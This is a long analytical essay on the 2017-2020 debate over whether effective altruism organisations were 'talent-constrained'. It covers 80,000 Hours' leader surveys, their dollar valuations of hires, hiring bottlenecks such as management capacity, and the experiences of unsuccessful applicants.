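| Philosophy | | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In both years, nobody surveyed thought the community as a whole needed more people whose main quality was enthusiasm for effective altruism. 80,000 Hours noted this in 2018 and said specific skills were scarce. In 2016 one leader had already asked for experienced generalists "as opposed to competent, young up-and-comers". Keen graduates could not have learned this from the general claim that the movement was short of talent.

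Government and policy experts topped the list for the community in both years, but few respondents wanted them at their own organisations. 80,000 Hours could not tell whether leaders wanted members to enter government, join policy organisations outside the movement or found new ones, but most of these jobs would not be at the organisations that had answered. The rise in demand for managers and operations staff fits Karnofsky's account of GiveWell, because these staff make it possible to employ others.

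In 80,000 Hours' 2017 survey, one leader described the problem in almost the same terms as Karnofsky. Asked how they might spend more to attract talent, the leader said the problem was less a lack of people with the potential to do the job than the difficulty of training recruits and learning to trust them. Another guessed that paying 50% more might increase hiring by about 10%, and that giving everyone the rise would add about 30% to total costs. If that one guess was typical, closing talent gaps with higher pay would have been expensive.

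### Who answered and who was left out

80,000 Hours tried to survey every organisation that had full-time staff and was founded by people who strongly identified with effective altruism. Respondents included three of its own staff in both 2017 and 2018, along with employees of the Centre for Effective Altruism, GiveWell, Open Philanthropy, MIRI and other groups. The surveys left out charities that many effective altruists supported but that were founded by people outside the movement, such as the Against Malaria Foundation and Mercy for Animals.

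Commenting on 80,000 Hours' forum announcement, a respondent to the 2017 survey objected to the balance of causes among participants. By this person's count, 14 of the 31 participants who worked at a named organisation worked on the movement itself or on comparing causes, 12.5 on the far future, 3 on poverty and 1.5 on animals. The surveyor replied that any definition would have a grey area and that the article listed who had taken part. The objection was mainly about which causes leaders preferred, but it also applies to the dollar figures, because Todd's examples suggested that animal charities had plenty of recruits and little money.

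In 2018, 80,000 Hours separately surveyed 13 people who worked on animal welfare or global poverty. Six of them put a value on recent hires, with medians of $275,000 for a senior hire and $37,500 for a junior one, less than a tenth of those in the main sample. The nine who rated their constraints gave talent 3.6 and funding 2.6 on a scale of 1 to 5. These ratings convert to 2.6 and 1.6 on the main survey's scale, almost the same as the main sample's. With so few answers, the combination of similar ratings and very different dollar values could be chance, but it is a reason not to treat a large dollar value as a measure of how short of people an organisation is.

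Some leaders' experience did not match this picture at all. Wildeford, who by then helped lead Rethink Charity, replied to 80,000 Hours' *Survey of EA org leaders about what skills and experience* (2018) that he had no trouble finding junior staff and was turning away strong senior applicants. He felt more limited by money and management capacity than by a lack of applicants, and he did not want to grow too fast. Jon Behar of The Life You Can Save, which encourages people to give to effective charities, wrote that money was overwhelmingly his organisation's constraint.

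### Why a recent hire is worth more than the next one

The dollar question measured ex post value, which is what an employee is worth once an organisation has found, trained and come to trust them. Someone choosing a career needs the ex ante value of a future hire, which is what an organisation can expect to gain when it still has to do all this and doesn't know how the person will turn out. 80,000 Hours had noted in both surveys that new recruits were worth less than recent ones, and it explained the distinction at length in *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value* (2018), a forum post published three days after it announced the 2018 results.

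An existing employee can be worth much more than the expected gain from hiring another. Suppose a junior employee is worth $450,000 over three years, the 2018 median, and finding and training another would take $100,000 of senior staff's time. Suppose also that the new recruit has a 60% chance of being as good as the current employee, and will otherwise leave early having achieved nothing. The expected gain from hiring is 60% of $450,000 minus $100,000, or $170,000. The director could truthfully answer the survey with $450,000 and still have a much weaker reason to advertise another post. Asking about a typical recent hire may also have raised the answers, if leaders thought first of people who had stayed.

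In the comments, the 80,000 Hours staff member who wrote the question explained its framing. They had doubted that leaders could remember what they once expected of a recruit without being influenced by how the person turned out, and had thought it would also be hard to forecast the value of a future hire. But they now thought the framing was "probably a mistake", because the two values differed much more than most readers understood.

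The post still described the figures as most relevant to someone with a job offer. A commenter named Alex, who had recruited for an organisation outside the movement, disagreed. Alex argued that an employer making an offer has already paid to assess the candidate, but most of the cost of training them and building trust is still to come. The question's author estimated that about half the costs had been incurred by then, depending on whether there had been a trial period, and added that donors would face the same costs if a charity used their money to hire. Alex replied that charities could also spend donations on raising salaries, advertising or grants to others.

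Todd then offered a simple model. An organisation spends $1 million a year and creates $10 million of value, and one more employee would add $1 million. That is only a 10% improvement, so managers may have better things to do than hire. Todd thought the employee would still do more good there than by earning to give, since each hire generated $1 million. Alex answered that the value of the managers' time had to be subtracted from the $1 million. If they could have created $950,000 by doing something else, the hire adds only $50,000, and a person who could donate more than that might do better to keep their job. Todd largely agreed, though he did not think hiring costs were the main reason for the high figures. Alex's objection holds whenever managers' time is the scarce resource, which is also when the survey's figures are least useful to the people most likely to rely on them.

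The words "or anyone" in the question raised another problem. In his comments on the survey announcement, Alex imagined an organisation choosing between a candidate who would create $500,000 a year and one who would create $400,000. The organisation gains only $100,000 when the first candidate applies. But if the second then finds nearly equally valuable work elsewhere, the world gains almost the full $500,000. Alex had once thought this likely, but by October 2018 he thought there was a more than 50% chance that the second candidate would be unemployed for some time or stay in an ordinary job and donate much less. In that case, an extra applicant adds little more than $100,000.

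### Four explanations in the 2019 recap

80,000 Hours returned to the figures in May 2019 in a set of rough notes, *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* It began by arguing that values in the millions were possible. GiveWell had about 25 employees and directed around $100 million a year to its recommended charities. If one researcher made those donations 3% more effective, that would be worth $3 million a year, or $9 million over three years. Subtracting $1 million a year for managers' time and $100,000 a year for salary would still leave $5.7 million.

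It then said the estimates were quite likely to be simply wrong. Most respondents had given the question only a couple of minutes. They could easily picture losing a colleague, but it was harder to think of all the ways they would adapt, or of everything they might do with the money. They might also have forgotten that a departure would free a manager's time, or exaggerated the value of their own organisation's work. Other errors could have made the estimates too low, since leaders might worry that high figures would put off donors, and might overlook the chance that a junior employee would one day manage others.

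A second possibility was that some hires are much better than others. Some people who have studied productivity argue that researchers' output varies a hundredfold. 80,000 Hours also used invented figures to show how a fixed management cost widens the gap. In its example, each employee takes up a tenth of a manager's time, worth $100,000 a year.

| Hire | Output per year | Management cost | Value added |
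|---|---|---|---|
| A | $150,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| B | $110,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| C | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |

A produces 36% more than B but adds five times as much, and C does useful work but is not worth hiring. The gap between A and B is this large because the management cost uses up most of the output. If managing each person cost $50,000, A would add $100,000 and B $60,000, less than twice as much. The example explains why an organisation might care a great deal about which applicant it gets and still reject competent people, but it does not explain why the survey answers were so large. Over three years, losing A would cost $150,000, or $120,000 if B could step in, well below the $450,000 median for a junior hire.

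Organisations that raised money easily might also have put a low value on donations. If an organisation can do only as much good with an extra $10 as another charity can with $1, it would need $3 million to make up for losing an employee whose work is worth $300,000 in donations to the other charity. Its answer would then reflect its funding more than the value of its staff. Respondents could have considered passing the money on, but 80,000 Hours doubted that many had. Differences in funding might explain the much lower values from animal and poverty charities, but those charities did not rate themselves as noticeably shorter of funds than the main sample did.

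The last explanation was that keeping an employee avoids the cost of finding another. In another illustrative example, if a search takes a month of senior staff time worth $100,000, anyone already in the job is worth $100,000 more than a similar outsider. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy had reported that in its 2018 recruitment of research analysts, it usually could not tell who would be a good fit until about two months into the trial. At $100,000 a month, though, a search would have to take four and a half months of senior time to explain the whole junior median, and two and a half years to explain the senior one. Still, 80,000 Hours accepted that if hiring costs were a major cause of the high figures, vetting was a key bottleneck for the movement.

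80,000 Hours did not know how much each explanation contributed, but it still thought the answers showed that leaders valued recent hires very highly, plausibly above six-figure donations to the same organisations. It recommended against relying on the numbers in career decisions, and said they were most relevant to recent hires who were thinking of leaving to earn money and donate it to their former employer. It advised everyone else to consider how much good the organisation did, their own fit with the role and the experience they would gain. The roughly 20 organisations had only 20 to 40 openings a year and accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. In 2017, by contrast, 80,000 Hours had said that, if the figures were right, many of these employees were having much more impact than they could by earning to give.

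### A replacement question and the 2019 survey

80,000 Hours also drafted a new question in which a genie offers a leader one of two gifts. The first is a new applicant who is better than the next best one by the same percentage as the leader's last hire seemed to be during assessment. The second is a sum of money for any organisations or people the leader chooses. The leader has to say what sum would do as much good for the world as the applicant. This removes several faults, since it asks about a future hire, allows the money to go elsewhere and compares two gains instead of a loss with a gain. The charity admitted that such a contrived question might be harder to answer reliably.

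Behar preferred questions about things that organisations could observe. Commenting that same month on the October forum post, he suggested asking organisations how hard they found it to fill junior and senior roles, how their pay compared with the market, and whether higher salaries or better access to candidates would help. The answers might have shown whether an employer who claimed to need people badly was willing to pay for them, though they would not have put a value on anyone's work.

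The Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours designed the next survey together around July 2019, and Gertler (2019) published the results that November in *EA Leaders Forum*. Of the 56 people who were sent the survey, 33 replied, including six from Open Philanthropy and four from the Future of Humanity Institute. It covered the community's needs and problems and how it should divide its resources, but the published results gave no dollar values for hires. Later surveys returned to the subject, including one by Rethink Priorities in 2024.

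Many of the same skills ranked highest. Rethink Charity (2019) reported the results as shares of all responses. For the community as a whole, government and policy expertise received 12.9% and management 12.3%. For respondents' own organisations, generalist research received 9.4%, operations 8.9% and management 7.8%. Mentions of operations had fallen more than those of any other skill since 2018, and Gertler thought the movement might have begun to close its gap in operations skills.

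The organisers also defined the talent rating more carefully. A score of 1 meant that an organisation could hire many outstanding candidates if it chose to, or if it had the money or "the capacity to absorb them". An institute with excellent applicants but nobody free to supervise them should therefore have answered 1. Even so, the average ratings for talent and funding barely changed from the year before. The organisations may really have been short of suitable applicants, or respondents may have skimmed the definition or counted the managers they lacked as missing talent.

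When respondents could name other constraints, they named management and the capacity to bring in new people far more often than any others. One wrote that their organisation could hire more researchers if it could offer them better supervision and guidance on what to study.

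## The 2018 revision towards specific skills and hiring limits

80,000 Hours began to narrow its recruiting before it changed its vocabulary. In November 2017, a staff member wrote in a comment on the forum post *Talent gaps from the perspective of a talent limited organization* that the charity was concentrating on the biggest career changes into its highest-ranked paths. It had also started hiring coaches who each specialised in one cause. But it still described most organisations as talent-constrained. During 2018, readers objected that causes had different needs and that organisations reporting a shortage were rejecting good people.

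### Different gaps in different causes

Spartz argued in *"EA" doesn't have a talent gap. Different causes have different gaps* (20 May 2018) that people who disagreed about whether effective altruism was short of talent or money were often thinking of different causes. She estimated each cause's needs separately.

| Cause | People needed | Money needed |
|---|---|---|
| Global poverty | about 10 | about $86 million |
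| Animal rights | 100 or more | little, for donors who agree with the main funder |
| Artificial intelligence | about 50 | little |
| Organisations serving the movement itself | about 20 | from very little to a few million dollars |

Poverty charities filled many of their posts from outside the movement. Spartz counted only about four openings for the movement's members in management and leadership, two in operations and four chances to found a new charity. By contrast, closing the money gap would take 1,720 people who each earned $100,000 and gave away half. In animal rights, the person who led Open Philanthropy's grants also ran a donation fund, and through the two he controlled nearly half the money in the field. Other donors would find little left to fund if they shared his priorities, but might find a great deal if they didn't.

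Spartz was not extremely confident in these numbers, especially the one for AI. A commenter said that if the whole AI safety community was only about 50 people, a gap of another 50 was large. Her figures also differ from Todd's definition because they count openings but not the value of filling each one. For example, filling each of ten openings in global poverty could be worth a large amount of money.

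She and Todd do seem to contradict each other on animal charities, the main exception to the shortage of people he had described. A reader asked about the discrepancy in May 2019. Another commenter on Spartz's post largely answered the question by quoting Lewis Bollard, who led the animal grants at Open Philanthropy. Bollard told the 80,000 Hours podcast in September 2017 that money had been the tighter limit until about eighteen months earlier, when Open Philanthropy entered the field. The number of funders giving more than $200,000 a year had since doubled. This fits Todd's argument that donors can close a funding gap quickly. But someone else in the thread thought animal charities lacked people largely because they lacked money, since most paid poorly even for non-profits.

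In a reply that appears to be his, Todd agreed that naming particular types of talent was often clearer. He explained that when 80,000 Hours called the landscape talent-constrained, it typically meant that committed people could generally do more good through direct work than by earning to give, "given our view of cause priorities". Someone who prioritised global poverty could therefore accept the same facts and reach the opposite conclusion about their own career.

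### Why the organisations were not hiring faster

The second objection came after 80,000 Hours published its survey results on 9 October. Wildeford, who had just reported turning away strong applicants, called it a "talent paradox" that organisations needed talent but many effective altruists could not get jobs at them. He wondered whether he was less picky than other employers, better at attracting candidates, or wrong about how good they were, and thought the last two unlikely. One participant suggested he should be pickier, because potential recruits differ greatly in how much they can achieve. Wildeford replied that he also saw large differences, but had still turned away a few people who he thought would have added an enormous amount. On 24 October he reported that Rethink Priorities, the research group he was hiring for, was taking on as many people as it responsibly could, at some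 risk, but still rejecting many others because it lacked money and managers.

80,000 Hours replied to these objections on 12 October. It gave several reasons why an organisation might value staff highly and still hire slowly, besides the difference between the value of a past hire and a future one.

One was a limit on growth. The surveyed organisations all had fewer than 30 staff and could train newcomers and build working relationships only so fast. An organisation of 20 growing by 25% a year has five places to fill. A better person in one of those places is worth a lot, but the sixth-best applicant must be turned away, however capable. 80,000 Hours had itself been advised to hire slowly by Y Combinator, a programme for start-ups, and it warned of "factorial growth" in possible sources of conflict as a team expands. That is an exaggeration if it meant conflicts between pairs of colleagues,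 but doubling a team still roughly quadruples the number of working relationships to maintain, from 45 pairs among 10 people to 190 among 20.

Two more reasons, the limits on managers' time and the need for trust, had already appeared in Karnofsky's account of GiveWell. Managers might be the only people who could make grants, write up reports or meet government officials, and this work could be worth more than an extra employee. An organisation might also value a person who could start high-stakes work with little oversight much more than someone just as able who could not.

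A bad hire could do more harm than the wasted salary. 80,000 Hours wrote that a single disgruntled employee could demoralise a team and temporarily undo the work of several good recruits. It added that even in well-run projects, many hires leave before their work has made up for the effort of finding and managing them. If four in five recruits each add 10 units of progress and the fifth sets the team back 30, the average recruit still adds 2. But a small team that takes on one person has a one in five chance of a setback it may not be able to withstand, so its managers could reasonably hire less often than the average would justify.

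Finally, some of the organisations had unusual views about morality or about how to reason and weigh evidence. A newcomer could not rely on common sense to stay aligned with such a team, so managers wanted people who shared its outlook. This led them to reject some candidates who looked suitable on paper. They also rejected people who had the ability but could not yet demonstrate it, and people who had the right skills but were poor at resolving conflicts.

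These reasons point to more than one shortage. More managers would create more places and more supervision. But an applicant who already shares the organisation's outlook, has a record that managers can check and needs little training would be useful even if the number of managers stayed the same. The reply therefore explained how organisations could reject many applicants and still be short of suitable people, but it did not show whether the shortage of managers or of suitable people mattered more.

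It did lead 80,000 Hours to change some of its advice. 80,000 Hours wrote that an organisation could be talent-constrained but not about to hire many people, and that most readers should not reorganise their careers around joining one. It said that over the next year it would try to more often suggest larger employers that could take on many people at once, such as government agencies and established foundations.

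### Organisational capacity, and senior and junior roles

Some readers thought this explanation undermined the word "talent" altogether. One commenter (Joel, according to the later essay *A naive analysis on if EA is Talent constrained*) wrote that the organisations were less limited by a lack of available talent than by "their capacity to deploy additional talent". He argued that nobody would call an organisation funding-constrained if it could not use more funding. Yet people were calling organisations talent-constrained when they could not use the talent already available, and the matching phrases made it easy to treat the two cases alike. He preferred "hiring bottleneck" or "organizational capacity bottleneck". Twelve minutes later, 80,000 Hours replied that it was preparing a post on whether to phase out such expressions.

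Another reader asked whether the argument was that existing managers could not absorb a large supply of valuable people, in which case the movement should fund new organisations and contract work. Todd replied that this was sometimes true. In other cases, he said, the top candidate was much better than the second because many of the roles required a very unusual set of skills, so finding more applicants was still useful.

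On 14 October a commenter, apparently the "Greg" another participant mentioned, proposed a distinction compatible with both views. He divided roles at organisations focused on the long-term future roughly into senior and junior.

For senior roles, the organisations would hire almost everyone who met a very high standard, such as being ready to run a research group, manage an organisation's operations or contribute real expertise in a subject. These people added little to managers' workloads because they managed others or needed little supervision. He thought "talent-constrained" did describe this situation.

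Junior roles had broader requirements and often existed partly to help new staff learn skills. There would never be enough of these roles for all the talented candidates, since even someone who trained junior staff full-time could not manage dozens at once. He worried that a 23-year-old management consultant would hear that organisations wanted good people, leave a promising career and end up applying for jobs indefinitely.

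He suggested that organisations publish exact requirements for the roles they could not fill, and the number of applicants per place for those they could fill. He also pointed out that people could learn many senior skills elsewhere, such as in graduate school or ordinary management jobs. A young person might therefore do best to spend several years outside the movement before applying to one of its organisations.

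### An illustration with three limits

An invented institute shows how the different claims fit together. The number of people it can hire this year is the smallest of three numbers:

hires = min(F / w, Q, S)

Here F is the money available for new salaries, w is the salary ($80,000), Q is the number of qualified applicants, and S is the number of recruits that managers have time to supervise. The last three columns show how many more people the institute could hire with one more qualified applicant, another $80,000, or one more manager who is already on the payroll and can supervise three recruits.

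| Invented case | Salaries it can pay | Qualified applicants | Supervision slots | Hires | One more applicant | One more salary | One more manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short of applicants | 5 | 2 | 6 | 2 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Short of money | 2 | 12 | 6 | 2 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Short of supervision | 5 | 12 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| Short of money and supervision | 3 | 12 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

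Joel had in mind the institute that is short of supervision. It rejects nine qualified people, although it has the money to pay two of them. A thirteenth qualified applicant would not increase the number of researchers. An extra manager would let the institute hire two more, after which money would become the limit.

In the last case, no single addition helps, but a salary and a manager together would allow one more hire. One commenter on the October reply argued that if an organisation has little room for either more people or more money, it hardly matters which it would prefer, and a newcomer should look elsewhere.

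Todd based his reply on the fact that the formula counts people and ignores how good they are. Suppose the institute short of supervision can rank its applicants accurately, and a thirteenth applies from the same pool as the first twelve. The newcomer has a 3 in 13 chance, or about 23%, of ranking in the top three and displacing someone. If that happens, the institute gains the equivalent of 0.3 of a hire if the newcomer is 1.3 times as good as the person displaced, and two hires if the newcomer is three times as good. Greg mentioned both ratios and thought the larger one might be nearer the truth, but nobody in the thread offered data. Once supervision is the limit, the case for encouraging more applicants depends heavily on that ratio.

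An applicant's seniority also affects how many people an institute can hire. Suppose the thirteenth applicant needs no supervision and can manage three recruits. If the institute short of supervision hires her from its existing budget, it has four salaries left and can supervise six junior people, so it can hire four. That makes five hires in total, whereas with another junior applicant it would still have made three.

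### The nine misconceptions

80,000 Hours published the promised post, *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'*, on 12 November 2018. The organisation accepted part of the blame for the confusion and listed nine misconceptions, warning that the list was rough and that its own views were still changing.

Its main correction was that a problem area is rarely short of talent in general. Work on AI, for example, needed people with particular combinations of research, policy or operations skills and knowledge of the issue. 80,000 Hours pointed out that roles with more specific requirements are harder to fill, so a talent gap may be evidence that most people cannot easily help. The phrase also implied that people who failed to get such jobs lacked talent, when they might be extremely talented in other ways.

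It proposed asking which resource a field most needs to make progress. The answer could be money, new ideas, public support, political influence, coordination, community building, operations, or leadership and management. It said the answer varies by problem, as Spartz had argued, and that global health was significantly shorter of funding than work on global catastrophes. It also noted that universities, governments and companies could absorb far more people than the movement's own non-profits.

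Two of the nine points concerned people and money. One was that shortages are a matter of degree, so a donation to a field that mainly needs researchers is usually still valuable. The other was that an organisation can be short of skills, money, both or neither. 80,000 Hours imagined one with a simple programme that needs little management but requires a large, expensive staff with rare skills that are hard to measure. It could lack both people and money. Others lack neither, but are held back by management, coordination or uncertainty about their plans. The institute short of supervision belongs in this last group, although under Joel's reading of common usage people would have called it talent-constrained.

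80,000 Hours added that an organisation can value its current staff highly without making hiring its first priority, and that higher pay does not always close a talent gap. It also warned that a shortage does not make it easy to get hired. A typical application process, it wrote, accepts 1% to 10% of applicants. An organisation three times as keen to hire as usual might accept 3% to 30%, which would still mean rejecting most people. Developing meat without slaughter seemed to need outstanding scientists, but very few readers could become one.

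Like Greg, 80,000 Hours suggested publishing the ratio of applicants to hires so that people could plan. In the comments on 80,000 Hours' forum copy of the article, one reader agreed, reasoning that nobody should depend on getting a job in the movement if 1,000 people were applying for 50 posts a year. Another doubted that the ratio would show how competitive a job was, since a Walmart in Washington accepted only about 2.6% of applicants. The ratio depends on who applies, and knowing the applicants' average quality does not help much either. If ten candidates have 15 years' experience, it makes little difference to a beginner's chances that the median candidate has less than a year. A more useful suggestion was that employers tell applicants which skills had distinguished the best candidates and which were common.

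80,000 Hours also worried about people who ruled themselves out too early, and was unsure whether to encourage applications more or less. In the October thread, a commenter named Denise had argued that doubling the number of applicants was worthwhile only if it improved the eventual hires enough to outweigh everyone else's lost time and motivation. The charity had agreed that there was a trade-off, but it had seen people assume a role was too competitive, not apply, and then do really well when an employer found them later. Another participant suggested getting more people to consider each job but fewer to apply, which clearer requirements might achieve.

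The last misconception was that shortages stay the same. Some positions that would have been hard to fill two years earlier were now attracting so many good applicants that employers could not tell the top ones apart. Organisations were also becoming better able to absorb staff as they settled their plans and built management teams. Both changes could ease the shortage. 80,000 Hours advised people planning to spend years learning a skill to consider needs over the next 5 to 20 years, because organisations usually described their needs for the next year or so.

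### A second definition

The article also gave a definition of "talent-constrained" that 80,000 Hours and others sometimes used. An organisation was talent-constrained if someone who could take a reasonably important job there would typically contribute more to it by taking the job than by earning to give. This is close to what Todd had apparently told Spartz, but it applies to one organisation instead of a set of causes. It compares the worker's contribution with what that person could donate, whereas the 2015 definition compared it with the salary.

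A footnote raised a problem with judging how short of people an organisation is by comparing the value of a hire's work with what that person could donate. Organisation A needs a chief operating officer, and the best candidates could earn a great deal elsewhere. Organisation B needs a lead community organiser, whose skills are in less demand in the private sector. Suppose, using invented figures, that each hire would add work worth $500,000 a year, and that the executive could donate $200,000 and the organiser $20,000. The executive's work is then worth 2.5 times the possible donation, and the organiser's is worth 25 times as much. B's ratio is higher because other employers pay organisers less, even though B is no shorter of people than A.

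The definition also does not specify whether to subtract a worker's salary from their contribution. Take the imaginary animal charity from the discussion of Todd's essay, which has no talent gap on the 2015 definition. Another organiser on $40,000 and another $40,000 in cash would each add 5 units of work a year. Suppose one of its volunteers could either take a job there or donate $10,000, which would add about 1.25 units. If her salary is not subtracted, she contributes more by taking the job, so the charity is talent-constrained. If it is subtracted, her net contribution from the job is zero and she would do better to donate.

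80,000 Hours thought the second definition could still be useful, but advised anyone using it to state the comparison in full. One reader of the forum copy objected that it could lead to ambiguity and confusion.

### What 80,000 Hours withdrew and what it kept

80,000 Hours withdrew the general claim about talent. It wrote that its highest-priority problems "aren't 'talent constrained' in general" and that the careers it ranked highest required a fairly narrow set of skills. It said it would aim to replace "talent constraints" with a more specific phrase, usually one naming the skills most needed.

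It kept the recommendation that had accompanied the phrase, that people who were a good fit for one of these bottlenecks should usually make filling it their first priority. It rarely thought that such people should put earning to give first. It also gave the same explanation for the shortage. Large funders, especially Open Philanthropy, had entered these fields from 2014, and demand for certain key staff had risen faster than the supply of people able to do the work. It wrote that this shortage "persists today".

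Everyone else could still build up skills and experience or earn to give, which 80,000 Hours continued to call a high-impact option. In his comments on the October survey, Wildeford had complained that earning to give had become depressing and low-status, and guessed that it might be the best choice for more than half of the people committed enough to fill in the movement's general survey. 80,000 Hours had agreed that the option could be excellent, but replied that most people who might eventually suit one of its priority paths should try that path first and keep a backup. The November article similarly advised readers to list jobs that might relieve a bottleneck, run small tests of their fit before committing, and spend a number of years on any option that seemed promising, keeping a backup plan throughout.

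The article mentioned management capacity and the capacity to absorb staff, but its proposed replacement for "talent" still described the people a field lacked. Readers could therefore learn more from it about whether their abilities were relevant than about whether any organisation had room for them. Joel's phrase would have drawn attention to whether organisations had room, but it would have poorly described the senior roles that Greg thought organisations would fill whenever they could.

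Todd's 2015 essay remained on the website, and 80,000 Hours did not put its warning about the term at the top of the page until April 2019, five months after the list of nine misconceptions appeared.

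## What applicants understood, and what happened when they applied

In February 2019, three months after 80,000 Hours published its list of misconceptions, someone posted *After one year of applying for EA jobs* (2019) on the forum under a pseudonym. The post reported 20 applications to the movement's organisations and no offer. It soon had about 100 votes. By one reader's count, no earlier post on the forum had more than 75.

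### Twenty applications

The applicant had ranked 16th among about 6,000 medical students in Germany and published eight peer-reviewed papers while studying. They applied for research, operations, management and grant-making roles at organisations such as Open Philanthropy, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Future of Humanity Institute. All the roles concerned the long-term future or the movement itself, and the applicant warned that jobs in global health or animal welfare might be different.

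The hours the applicant listed add up to 298, or seven to eight working weeks. They guessed that the total would double if it included finding vacancies, choosing between them and looking into visas. The longest application took 50 hours and ended after a second work test. The applicant was paid for some of their time in four of the 20 processes.

The applicant withdrew from three of the 20 applications, one organisation decided to hire nobody, and another never replied. One application was for a research grant. Five reached what the applicant believed was the final stage and took 99 hours in all. Finalists usually got feedback, and the applicant was generally told that they were good enough to hire but that someone else was better. Employers have reasons to be kind to finalists, but if the feedback was accurate, most of these posts had at least two suitable candidates.

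The applicant also described the message they felt they had been getting from the movement, stressing that it was inaccurate and that nobody had literally said it. The message was that the long-term future mattered most and was not short of money, so there was little point in earning to give, but that the movement desperately needed people. After 20 applications, it became "when we said that we need people, we meant capable people. Not you."

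They had expected to find a job easily. In the comments they called this expectation "clearly my fault", but they had been to several of the movement's conferences, talked to dozens of people and read most of 80,000 Hours' advice. If they had known the odds, they would have applied a few times and looked for work in biosecurity (preventing pandemics and biological attacks) in the meantime.

### Other applicants' experiences

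Some of the people who replied had been hired. One commenter's search began when Open Philanthropy referred them to an event for people interested in operations. They spent about 70 hours on interviews and tests over five months in 2018, counting travel time at half, and then 60 hours on a trial at the Centre for Effective Altruism. The Centre, which had roughly as many openings as people on trial, gave them a job. Employers paid them $1,530 for tests and $1,500 for the trial.

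Another commenter had spent at least 101 hours on applications that year. Open Philanthropy rejected them, but they got a place on the Future of Humanity Institute programme that had turned down the post's author. The commenter had spent 30 hours on that application, compared with the author's 50. They could afford the search because they had more than $10,000 in savings and could move back in with their parents, and they thought the movement was losing people who had neither option.

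A recent graduate of a leading university reported more than 20 unsuccessful applications in seven months. The search had worsened their depression and anxiety, and they had gradually stopped thinking of themselves as an effective altruist. Someone else, who had spent a year and a half severely depressed while trying to work in the movement, pointed out that applicants may have to quit their jobs to do a two-week trial.

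Accounts like these are self-selected. A person who got the first job they applied for had little reason to add up their hours, and the applicant who wrote the post agreed that they were probably unusual in applying so often. Long searches also happen outside effective altruism. One commenter noted that scientists with doctorates often apply for 50 or more professorships, which can easily take over 100 hours.

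A run of failed applications is also weak evidence about the applicant. 80,000 Hours said these organisations usually accept fewer than 10% of applicants, and sometimes far fewer. The chance of getting no offer from the 17 applications the author completed can be calculated for several acceptance rates, if each application is treated as independent.

| Chance of an offer from each application | Chance of no offer from 17 |
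|---|---|
| 10% | 17% |
| 5% | 42% |
| 2.5% | 65% |

Even someone with twice the average chance could easily have had such a year. Employers who look for the same qualities tend to reject the same people, so long runs of failure are more common than they would be if applications were independent.

The post and its replies show that a very strong academic record was not enough, and that someone who had read the advice closely could still badly misjudge the odds. They cannot show how many applicants had this experience, or whether employers passed over people they should have hired.

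### Two hiring rounds from the employers' side

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's 2018 search for research analysts, replied to the post at length. The following month he published *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* (2019). The search was one of Open Philanthropy's main priorities that year, and Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* describes it as a full-year effort, from an announcement in February to five hires by December.

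Applicants went through a CV screen, three take-home work tests, an interview and a three-month in-person trial. Open Philanthropy paid for the tests. It gave people in the trial a salary, health insurance and help with moving, plus three months' severance if it did not hire them. Fewer than 1% of applicants explicitly withdrew.

Muehlhauser said that more than a hundred applicants had very strong CVs and seemed to share Open Philanthropy's aims, but he did not say how many people had applied in total. He looked closely at the 58 who did best on the work tests. The organisation invited 17 people to a trial, and 12 took part. It hired four of those 12, and a fifth person who did so well on the tests that no trial was required.

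He concluded that the pool of talent was strong but that Open Philanthropy's "current ability to assess and deploy" it was weak. The hiring committee usually needed two months to judge a trial participant, and he doubted that it could do so in less than four to six weeks. Much of the work was also new to Open Philanthropy. For example, analysts were supposed to evaluate its past grants, but it had no finished evaluation to show them and was still working out what one should look like. Writing the missing guides and examples could take years. Trial participants found the programme more stressful than its organisers had realised, and often did not know how they would be judged.

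Muehlhauser suspected that several people Open Philanthropy turned down could have excelled there. In the comments on the February post, he added that Open Philanthropy's process probably rejected many people who would have been a strong fit or become one with three months of training. When someone did moderately or badly on the third work test, the committee often had no idea whether they would suit the job.

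The round therefore suggests that Open Philanthropy was short of people who could do the work without much help, since only a third of those on trial got a job. There were also plenty of people who might have learned to do the work, but Open Philanthropy could not train them or reliably identify them. An applicant who read that it was short of talent could not have known which of these groups it meant.

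The Effective Altruism Foundation, a small organisation outside the movement's main centres in Oxford and the San Francisco Bay Area, ran a quicker and simpler search for one research analyst and one operations analyst. According to *Takeaways from EAF's Hiring Round* (2018), it received 66 applications in two weeks, gave four people a trial, made two offers and extended a third person's trial. The median candidate was a worse fit for the work than the foundation had expected, but the best candidates were a better fit.

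The search took about 400 hours of staff time, or 200 for each offer. The foundation thought this was worthwhile, and recommended that small organisations hire slowly and hire nobody if they could not find a great candidate. It had enough applicants for these two posts, but each additional post would have taken more time from the same few people.

Most unsuccessful applicants spent much less time than the applicant who wrote the February post. Charity Science, another small organisation in the movement, commented that it had rejected half its applicants after about three hours of work and 95% after 17 hours or less. It hired 2.5%. Charity Science had first estimated that a CV and cover letter took one hour, after asking roughly four people who had got the job, but raised the estimate to three hours when other commenters objected. The February applicant's total was high partly because they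 kept getting past the early stages, where most applications end.

### The 2020 essay that pooled the cases

In *A naive analysis on if EA is Talent constrained*, from March 2020, a disappointed reader of 80,000 Hours tried to use cases like these to test whether organisations in the movement were talent-constrained at all. The reader had followed the charity's advice since 2017, had taken a year-long online data science course, and was about to study statistics to apply for research jobs.

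The essay counted an organisation as talent-constrained if it was actively hiring and could not find skilled people. Open Philanthropy and the Effective Altruism Foundation did not qualify, because both had filled their posts from a strong pool of applicants. Neither did Rethink Charity or The Life You Can Save, whose leaders had said they were not short of applicants. Applications to Charity Entrepreneurship, which trains people to found charities, had risen from 140 to about 2,000 in a year, for 15 to 20 places. The author found a clear shortage only in one kind of research on AI strategy.

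These cases are good evidence against the idea that organisations in the movement would take any capable person, but they do not show whether the organisations were short of talent. The essay assumed that Open Philanthropy had wanted five analysts, but Muehlhauser had said only that it hired five. It might have hired more if more people had been ready for the work. A member of 80,000 Hours' staff made a similar point in reply. By Todd's 2015 definition, an organisation can fill every post and still have a talent gap.

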